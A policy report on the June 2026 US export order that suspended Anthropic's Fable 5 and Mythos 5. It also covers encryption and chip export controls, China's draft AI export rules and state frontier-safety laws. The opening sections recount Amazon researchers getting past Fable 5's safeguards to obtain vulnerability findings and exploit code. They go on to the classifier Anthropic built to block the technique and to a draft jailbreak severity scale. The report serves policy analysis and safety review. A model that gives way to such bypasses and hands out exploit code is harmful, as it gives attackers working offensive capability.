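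The order began when researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Rasser (2026) reports in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $25 billion more, so it stood to lose from a shutdown. Fortune (2026) noted that some analysts doubted Amazon's motives, and that some reports said it went to Anthropic first.

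The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. One official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the risk memo on Anthropic, later said the controls followed within two hours of the refusal.

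Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It added that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. Both accounts could be true if officials asked for a withdrawal and Anthropic thought their evidence was too weak to justify one.

The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It required Anthropic to get a licence before transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply. He cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, but did not describe the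 flaw or the evidence for that risk.

### Why an order about foreigners stopped service for everyone

Under the export rules, a foreign person is broadly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States. Anthropic could not comply by blocking foreign internet addresses, because a French engineer working in Chicago without permanent residency is also a foreign person. It would have had to serve only citizens and permanent residents inside the country, and it had no reliable way to identify them. Many people also use Claude through other companies' products, so Anthropic may never deal with them directly.

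The order took effect immediately, and the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) says the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no time to build a checking system, so it disabled both models for all customers but left its older models running.

Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests that the complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose, which is possible, since it also affected Americans. But few companies would guess their users' citizenship when a wrong guess could be a crime.

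The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Rozenshtein pointed out that it could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. If it collects that data, a second order might cut off only foreigners and leave Americans connected. That would make the order easier for Washington to impose, but allies would still lose access.

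### How the restrictions came off

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts wrote to the administration on June 14 in support of Anthropic. The next day, Anthropic's technical staff met officials, including the national cyber director, at the Commerce Department, and talks continued for two weeks.

| Date | Step | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases the models | The public | Selected Glasswing partners |
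| June 12 | Lutnick requires a licence | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 | Lutnick exempts listed organisations | No customers | US organisations on the government's list |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls on both models | The public, from July 1 | The listed organisations, with talks on adding more |

Lutnick wrote in his second letter that the talks had "yielded significant progress". The exemption covered foreign employees of the listed organisations and of Anthropic, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Of the two models, the government restored the one with fewer safeguards first, which makes sense because it knew who would be using it.

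Anthropic and the government spent part of this time checking Amazon's report. Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tried could also reproduce the exploit demonstration, and all of these models had stayed on the market during the shutdown.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests and answers. It blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The company also keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse, which repeated attempts would make easier to spot.

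CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the testing undercuts the case for the order, because the old safeguards were supposedly too weak to make Fable 5 safe for foreigners to use. But this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view. Axios reported after the June 26 letter that it was still unclear how Anthropic had resolved the government's concerns.

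The disagreement is partly about how serious a small bypass is. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past them still can't reach anything dangerous. In its view, Amazon's technique got only into this safety margin. Sacks described the same bypass as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Officials also had reason to be cautious, since Fable 5 has the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5 and a second gap might have exposed more of them. The published evidence, almost all of which came from Anthropic, favours the company's view.

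### The letter and the two laws behind it

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) privately tells one company that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without public comment. BIS normally controls a technology by publishing a rule that applies to every exporter, but it had already used such letters for Nvidia's chips.

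Other departments also have less say over these letters. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the Anthropic letter had gone through no interagency review and had not needed one, S&P Global (2026) reported. He said the letter was based on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and named CAISI as the body that does such assessments.

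The letter relied on two legal powers. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that another part of section 4817 requires. In the same letter, published as the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked when officials had first raised the problem with Anthropic and whether other models had the same ability. Kessler's later answer explains why the department can issue an "is informed" letter without the usual review, but it does not settle whether the department can also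 skip the steps in section 4817.

The other power, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. The law firm Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for this concern, but its *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for using it to restrict every foreign person in the world. Officials could reply that a Russian or Chinese agency would disguise itself by using an account in a third country. That is a fair point about enforcement, but the same argument would justify a worldwide ban on almost any online product.

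### Whether Anthropic was exporting anything

The regulations also treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. For example, an American chip designer who shows controlled blueprints to a colleague from India may need the same licence as for sending them to India.

The main objection to the order is that an ordinary Claude user receives no such technology. The weights stay on American servers while the user sends a question and gets an answer. BIS itself said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In 2016 it added that potential access to a technology does not count as a release, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains.

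Congress also seems to have thought that the law did not cover remote access. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to it, and the bill was still pending when Lutnick sent the letter.

The government's best reply is that the model's output can itself be an export. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If Fable 5 wrote working attack code for someone abroad, that information would have crossed the border, wherever the weights were. Rozenshtein finds this argument plausible. But it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if the safeguards could not reliably stop the dangerous answers, so the legal question depends on how the factual dispute about the bypass is resolved.

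The letter makes this defence harder to make. It named the two models instead of any kind of output, and did not say which controlled items the outputs would help to build. *Harvard Law Review* adds that answers a model has not yet written look more like potential access than a release. An order limited to specified cyber outputs would have fitted the regulations better.

The government could make two other arguments. One is that a foreign company could ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and others of doing this. But programmers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with difficulty, and the regulations don't treat showing a foreigner the finished program as a deemed export.

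The other argument is that some of Anthropic's foreign employees may work directly with the weights. This is the clearest case of releasing technology, but it would justify only a small part of the order.

Sanctions law might not have worked better. It already restricts some cloud services to Russia, but the main sanctions statute exempts "informational materials", and a company could argue that a chatbot's answers qualify.

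### The abandoned rule on model weights

The Biden administration had tried a more conventional approach with its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which added an entry, ECCN 4E091, to the list of technologies that need an export licence. The entry covered the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, except open-weight models.

The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, saying it "stifled American innovation". *Harvard Law Review* describes this as a rescission, while Mayer Brown describes it as a policy of non-enforcement. Either way, the administration was not enforcing any licence requirement for weights when Fable 5 came out.

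The old rule had weaknesses. The amount of computing used in training is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and a rule about weights would not have stopped a foreign hacker from using a hosted model. But developers could read it in advance, work out whether it applied to them and plan for it. The June order went further by covering the use of a model as well as possession of its weights, but it set no threshold that other developers could check.

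Mayer Brown suggests a middle course in which BIS would identify the technical features that worry it and publish them in a temporary category of the control list. This would give every developer the same warning, although a published threshold can go out of date quickly, as UK AISI's cyber ranges show.

### What the government got in 18 days

Officials learned less from the order than its severity might suggest. Amazon had already told them about the bypass. Their agreements with Anthropic allowed testing after release, so CAISI could have examined the new safeguards without an export order. The negotiations produced a joint review of Amazon's report and a comparison with other models, but the government could have asked for both before sending the letter.

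The order had more effect on what Anthropic did. If Sacks's account is right, the company refused a request to fix or withdraw the model and then, under the order, changed its safeguards in under three weeks. It also set up a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock and opened a programme through which outside researchers could submit them.

Anthropic made several promises to the government when the controls ended:

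- It will give officials expanded early access to powerful new models and their safeguards, with its own staff working alongside the testers.
- It will investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify the government and share the new safeguards for testing.
- It will set aside computing power for government tests and research.
- It will work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

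Much of this builds on cooperation that Anthropic says had lasted nearly two years. The promise of computing power could matter most, because CAISI is so small. None of the promises is a legal duty under the export rules, and the main sanction for breaking one is the threat of another letter. Voluntary review now seems to work this way for Anthropic, which still agrees to the tests but knows the government may act if it refuses.

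Anthropic is also drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The draft rates a technique by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two criteria. Press reports suggest that it took little skill, so it might score higher on the third. If officials and Anthropic had agreed on such a scale by June 12, they would at least have been judging the technique by the same criteria.

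### What it cost users and allies

Anthropic said the order had recalled a model deployed to "hundreds of millions of people". Most of them lost a product they had used for three days and could go back to an older Claude model. Some businesses already depended on it. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that builds AI tools for lawyers, said each day without Fable 5 was eroding its ability to survive, according to TechSpot. Its employees in Canada would have lost access even if Anthropic had kept the model running for Americans.

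Glasswing partners lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, although Amazon's finding concerned Fable 5. The partners had been using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own software before attackers did, so an order meant to prevent cyberattacks also took away a tool for defending against them. Programmers are still affected, though less severely, because the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding.

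Allied governments learned that they could lose access without warning. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the order withdrew it days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The think tank also warned that restricting foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence allies share about dangerous models. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, cautions against seeing the order as a deliberate "kill switch" aimed at Europe. The published parts of the letter do not single Europe out. Whatever the motive, a European hospital or bank that relies on an American model would have to plan for another shutdown.

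Rasser's main criticism is that the United States had no trusted process for checking a claim like Amazon's and choosing a proportionate response. Officials relied on one company's report about another company's product, and nobody outside the talks could judge who was right. Rasser proposes a security review agency created by law, with emergency powers written for the purpose. Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. The export order was not transparent and had no published criteria, and it came only ten days after Executive Order 14409 called for a voluntary framework.

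### Threats since June

No other letter of this kind to an AI developer has become public, but the government's power to send one seems to have influenced OpenAI almost immediately. On June 26 OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and gave officials the partners' names. OpenAI called this a short-term step. There is no evidence that anyone threatened OpenAI with an export order, though Fable 5 was still offline when OpenAI agreed to the request.

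By mid-July the administration was deciding which companies could have early access to the newest models, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the arrangement de facto licensing.

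Officials have made the threat openly. Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the route in the June executive order. In October Michael, a vice chair of the White House's AI task force who handles its relations with developers, said export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). Congress created this power to keep technology from adversaries, and officials now use it to get American companies to cooperate.

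No court has ruled on whether this is lawful. Legion sued on June 23, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing and had both models back in use within three weeks. By contrast, its lawsuits over the Pentagon's designations have lasted since March. Another developer that received such a letter would have the same reason to negotiate, so the legal question could stay open through several more orders.

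## Older export controls: encryption software and AI chips

The June order was improvised, but governments can also apply export law routinely. The US government has reviewed commercial encryption products since the 1990s and has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Encryption review is the nearest precedent for using export law to examine software regularly. The chip controls apply to the hardware developers need to train and run models.

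### How the government reviewed encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of possible keys, so longer keys are harder to guess. In the early 1990s the US State Department treated strong encryption as a munition. Companies could easily export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than about 40 bits, because intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign communications.

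President Bill Clinton moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department in November 1996 through Executive Order 13026. The department then loosened the rules in stages.

| Year | What companies could export |
|---|---|
| 1996 | 56-bit products after a one-time review, if the company promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys |
| 1998 | 56-bit products after a review, without that promise |
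| 2000 | Products with keys of any length, to most non-government customers, after a review |
| 2010 | Most products without waiting for a review, if the company classified them itself and listed them in an annual report |

For a review, the exporter sent the Commerce Department a technical description of the product, with a copy for the NSA. The description had to name the encryption algorithms and key lengths, explain how the product created and managed keys, and identify any components from other companies. Under the 2000 rules, the exporter could usually start exporting after 30 days unless officials objected, but time officials spent waiting for answers to their questions didn't count. If the product was source code, officials could ask to see the parts that handled encryption.

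For some products, the exporter also had to report its sales twice a year, including the recipients and quantities. The government therefore learned how a product worked before it went abroad and, in some cases, who bought it. More sensitive products, such as some network equipment, still need the 30-day review.

Officials reviewing encryption exports mostly read documents. This worked because an encryption product's designers know its algorithm and key length and can write them down. An AI developer can describe how it trained a model but can't reliably list everything the model can do, so officials would need test results as well. A similar review for AI would probably resemble CAISI's testing, with a filing requirement and a deadline added. It would not cover domestic releases, since American companies could sell strong encryption at home without export review.

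### Bernstein's lawsuit and the retreat from strict controls

Daniel Bernstein, then a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code. The State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that source code is speech and that the government was making him ask permission to publish it.

A federal judge in San Francisco agreed with him, and in May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the decision two to one. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code to communicate ideas to each other. It also objected that the licensing system gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a final decision and provided no proper court review.

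The decision never became binding precedent, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the Commerce Department let people publish encryption source code online if they notified the government. A court dismissed what remained of the case in 2003. Another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code.

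Open-weight developers could use Bernstein's argument, but it fits them less well because people can't read a model's weights and learn from them the way they can with source code. The complaint about unlimited discretion would apply more easily, especially to a private letter like the one Anthropic received.

Litigation was only one reason the government dropped the controls. Foreign companies were selling strong encryption, and a team at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries in 1999. American software companies were losing sales, and online shopping needed strong encryption everywhere. The controls also weakened security long after they ended. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could force many websites to fall back on the weak "export-grade" encryption of the 1990s, which servers and browsers still supported.

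Encryption controls led companies such as Netscape to ship weaker versions of their products abroad, which made users less safe. The review process lasted longer than the limits on key length because it burdened companies much less and still gave the NSA useful information.

### How the chip controls work

AI chips are easier to control than software because somebody has to manufacture and ship them. American rules classify chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The strictest category begins at a TPP of 4,800, or 1,600 for chips that pack their computing power densely.

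Thresholds encourage companies to design around them. The first rules, in October 2022, also limited how fast a chip could exchange data with others, and Nvidia sold China a version that was just slow enough to comply. The Commerce Department closed that gap a year later. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had much less computing power but was useful for running models because it had plenty of memory bandwidth.

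An exporter that needs a licence has to tell BIS, the Commerce Department's export bureau, who is buying the chips and where they will go. BIS can attach conditions and send officers to check that the chips are there. Staffing limits these end-use checks. In 2023 the think tank CNAS noted that one officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Nvidia's own information about its customers is also incomplete. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* explains that Nvidia sells to computer makers, who build servers and sell them on to data centres and cloud companies.

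### Looser sales to China, tighter rules on renting

The Trump administration loosened the controls in 2025. In May it abandoned the Biden-era limits on chip exports to many countries, and in August it announced a deal that would let Nvidia and AMD sell some chips in China if they gave the US government 15% of the proceeds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). In December Trump agreed to allow sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200 chip for a 25% fee, JD Supra reported.

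BIS (2026) put the December decision into a rule in January. It now reviews licence applications case by case, instead of presuming refusal, for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Among other conditions, the Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chip's performance and security. No comparable testing requirement applies to AI models.

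In November, a House committee chairman released licensing records showing that the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 11. None had shipped by that date, and Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Chinese companies couldn't buy the best chips, but they could apparently rent them legally in other countries, and data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and nearby countries grew to meet the demand. On November 16, 2026, BIS released a rule to restrict such rentals. It requires a licence for chips going to any data centre worldwide if the supplier knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country, or to such a company's subsidiary.

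That threshold equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, those chips would take about two years to do 2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly what the largest known Chinese training runs have used. The rule therefore allows enough computing power for smaller projects, but not enough to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

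The rule also creates new records. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers must get checks from foreign data centres on who owns the centres' customers. If a data centre won't provide this information, the supplier must resolve that warning sign before shipping. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too. American-owned buyers there are exempt only if the exporter files monthly reports listing the parties and the quantity and performance of the chips.

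Companies have good reason to complain about one part of the rule. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), BIS now says that renting chips to Chinese companies in this way has been illegal since 2023, although few in the industry had read the earlier rule that way. Data centres that already provide this much computing power to restricted customers have 90 days to get a licence. The same rule formally repealed the unenforced control on model weights.

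### How many chips reach China anyway

CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a median of 140,000. The 880,000 chips that the Commerce Department approved are more than six times that median. If Nvidia and AMD delivered them, licensing policy would matter more than smuggling.

Prosecutors have documented smaller amounts. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. The department said participants had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company. Such cases prove that smuggling happens on a commercial scale, but they are little help in estimating the total because they cover only people who got caught.

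The best-known current case concerns Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month, according to IBTimes UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'*. The case went to the Justice Department late that year. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies named, on November 23, 2026, about two years after it began investigating.

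Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he blamed a supply chain too complicated to track, denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted anything, and said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. His admission is significant because Nvidia has a commercial interest in playing the problem down, but his reported testimony included no estimate of how much smuggling occurs.

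The chip controls seem to have made computing power scarce in China. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed gaps in the model's general knowledge to training it with less computing power than leading competitors used. A month later Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, leaving little for research.

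Outside estimates support developers' claims of a shortage, though developers might exaggerate one to explain a weak result or win government support. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), no released Chinese model had passed 10²⁶ training operations by October 20, 2026, and the largest had used about a fifth of that. CAISI's estimates of a gap of several months suggest that the controls have slowed Chinese developers without stopping them.

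### Proposals to check where chips are

One way to detect smuggling is to check roughly where each chip is. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a reply that only it could have signed. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in mainland China. A slower reply is harder to interpret, because a congested network also causes delays.

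The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require such a mechanism, or another tracking method, for advanced chips sent abroad. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gave the department up to a year to impose the requirement and counted periodic inspections as one acceptable method. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that smugglers can prepare for scheduled inspections and argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice. The criticism is fair, and the problem would be easy to fix.

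The bill is close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, agreed on December 3 to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, as it has done every year for decades. Another measure in the defence bill would block sales to China, for at least 18 months, of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200.

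Nvidia and other chipmakers had argued through an industry group that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. Days before the hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud customers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips' locations for government audits. The timing suggests that pressure from Congress led Nvidia to act before any law passed.

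### What chip records show about a model

A government can use records of chip sales to see who could train a large model. For example, the licences approved by May included 75,000 chips for Alibaba. If all of them were H200s running at 40% of their peak speed, Alibaba could reach 10²⁶ operations in about 39 days. American officials would know about that capacity before Alibaba used it to train a model, and so earlier than they could learn anything by testing the finished model.

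The records can't show whether Alibaba would use the chips to train one large model, train several small ones or answer customers' questions. The November rule requires a little more information about use, because it exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers, and companies must file with BIS to use the exemption. The rule also covers customers that train or provide models for companies in restricted countries, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

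Chip records also share a weakness with the abandoned rule on model weights, because training compute is only a rough guide to a model's ability. CAISI and UK AISI had to run Kimi K3 to learn about its hacking ability, which they could not have learned from Moonshot's chip purchases.

### China's draft controls on AI technology

China has proposed applying export law to AI models themselves. On October 16, 2026, its commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's export control list. The draft would ban the export of six and require a licence for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

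The proposed bans include software that generates malicious code able to attack critical infrastructure, and models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data", the most sensitive category. The licence requirement would apply to AI tools for finding software flaws, certain chip designs and the technology for linking more than 10,000 AI chips, among other things. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists three alternative tests that would bring a large model's weights, source code and architecture under the licence requirement:

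- The developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights.
- It ranks in the world's top ten for certain abilities at the time of export.

ChinaTalk found four Chinese models above the size threshold, including Kimi K3. The ranking test is much vaguer, because the draft does not name a ranking body and a model could qualify on one narrow measure. The entries for flaw-finding tools and AI agents also set performance thresholds. To know whether the rules apply, a company would have to measure its system's capabilities, which American chip controls never require.

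The draft treats a restricted model differently depending on how it goes abroad. The table follows the ministry's explanation, which ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces.

| What the Chinese company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use the model through an app, website or programming interface | No licence |
| Installs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Licence, which may be automatic |
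| Installs the model on another company's servers abroad | Licence |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | Licence, which may be automatic |
| Shares weights that are already public | No licence |

China's approach is nearly the reverse of the June order on Claude, which stopped foreigners from using models whose weights never left American servers. It fits the usual idea of an export better because it applies when the technology itself moves, but it does nothing about a foreign user who gets dangerous help through an app.

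The bans and licences are still proposals, but a duty to register exports took effect on the day the ministries published the draft. Until the final list comes into force, a company must register before it sells or licenses a listed technology abroad, or passes control of it to a foreign owner. On the form, the company lists the recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected value of the deal, according to etnet's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). American encryption exporters made similar filings, with less about the transaction and apparently more about how the product worked.

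A social media account linked to the state broadcaster said on October 22 that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) described this as approval, but registration is not a licence, and the Beijing law firm warns against confusing the two. MiniMax said it had registered some recent models and some it was about to release, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*. The ministry therefore learns about some open models before the public does, although nothing in the published accounts suggests that it tests them.

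The draft could also change how companies build and release models. ChinaTalk notes that a developer could publish a large model before the rule is final, since public technology is exempt, or keep a new one just under 2 trillion parameters. Staying under that limit may not appeal to Alibaba, which said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). To publish their weights, Alibaba would depend on the ministry's promise that permission for open models will be close to automatic.

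## Published safety plans and incident reports in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois require the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. None of their laws requires developers to get approval before releasing a model.

California was the first of the three states to act. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, then signed the narrower SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on January 1, 2027, though Illinois gives developers another year to meet the most demanding duties.

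### Who must publish and report what

SB 53 applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Most of the duties fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and New York and Illinois use the same figure. ChinaTalk found that no released Chinese model had passed 10²⁶ operations by October 2026, so SB 53 probably doesn't apply to any Chinese developer yet.

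A large developer must publish a safety plan, which California calls a frontier AI framework. The plan must explain how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about that risk, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights. It must also cover the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets round human oversight. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or escaping control.

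When the company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It also sends the state confidential summaries of any assessments of risks from internal use, normally every three months.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on condition that lawmakers bring it closer to California's law, according to Davis Polk. The act still has a much shorter reporting deadline than California's law and lets a new state office write further rules (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The Illinois dates below come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the penalties from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, and the reporting rule from Particle News' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI*, which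 described the bill before the governor signed it.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety plans and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
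| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who enforces the law | Attorney General | The new state office and the Attorney General | Attorney General |

California also protects some whistleblowers. Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager, and the developer may not punish them for it. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the response to their report. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to the bill narrowed the group of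 employees it protects. Other staff must rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

Illinois also protects employees who raise AI safety concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. New York's act appears to leave such protection to general labour law.

### How a company's own plan becomes enforceable

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety plans they publish, but it lets them decide what those plans promise. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier draft of the bill set no particular standards and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

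Suppose a plan promises that an outside firm will test each model's hacking ability before the developer's staff use the model widely. If the developer skips the test, the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million, even if the model has harmed nobody. The Attorney General can also sue if the developer falsely says it ran the test, unless it made the statement in good faith and had reasonable grounds.

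The developer can also drop the promise without the state's permission, but it has to publish the changed plan and a justification within 30 days. It may redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes if it describes what it removed and keeps the full version for five years.

The maximum penalty of $1 million is small for companies of this size. It is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that brings in $500 million, and the leading developers earn far more. A public finding that a company had broken its own safety plan might do more damage than the fine.

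### The intrusions of July 2026

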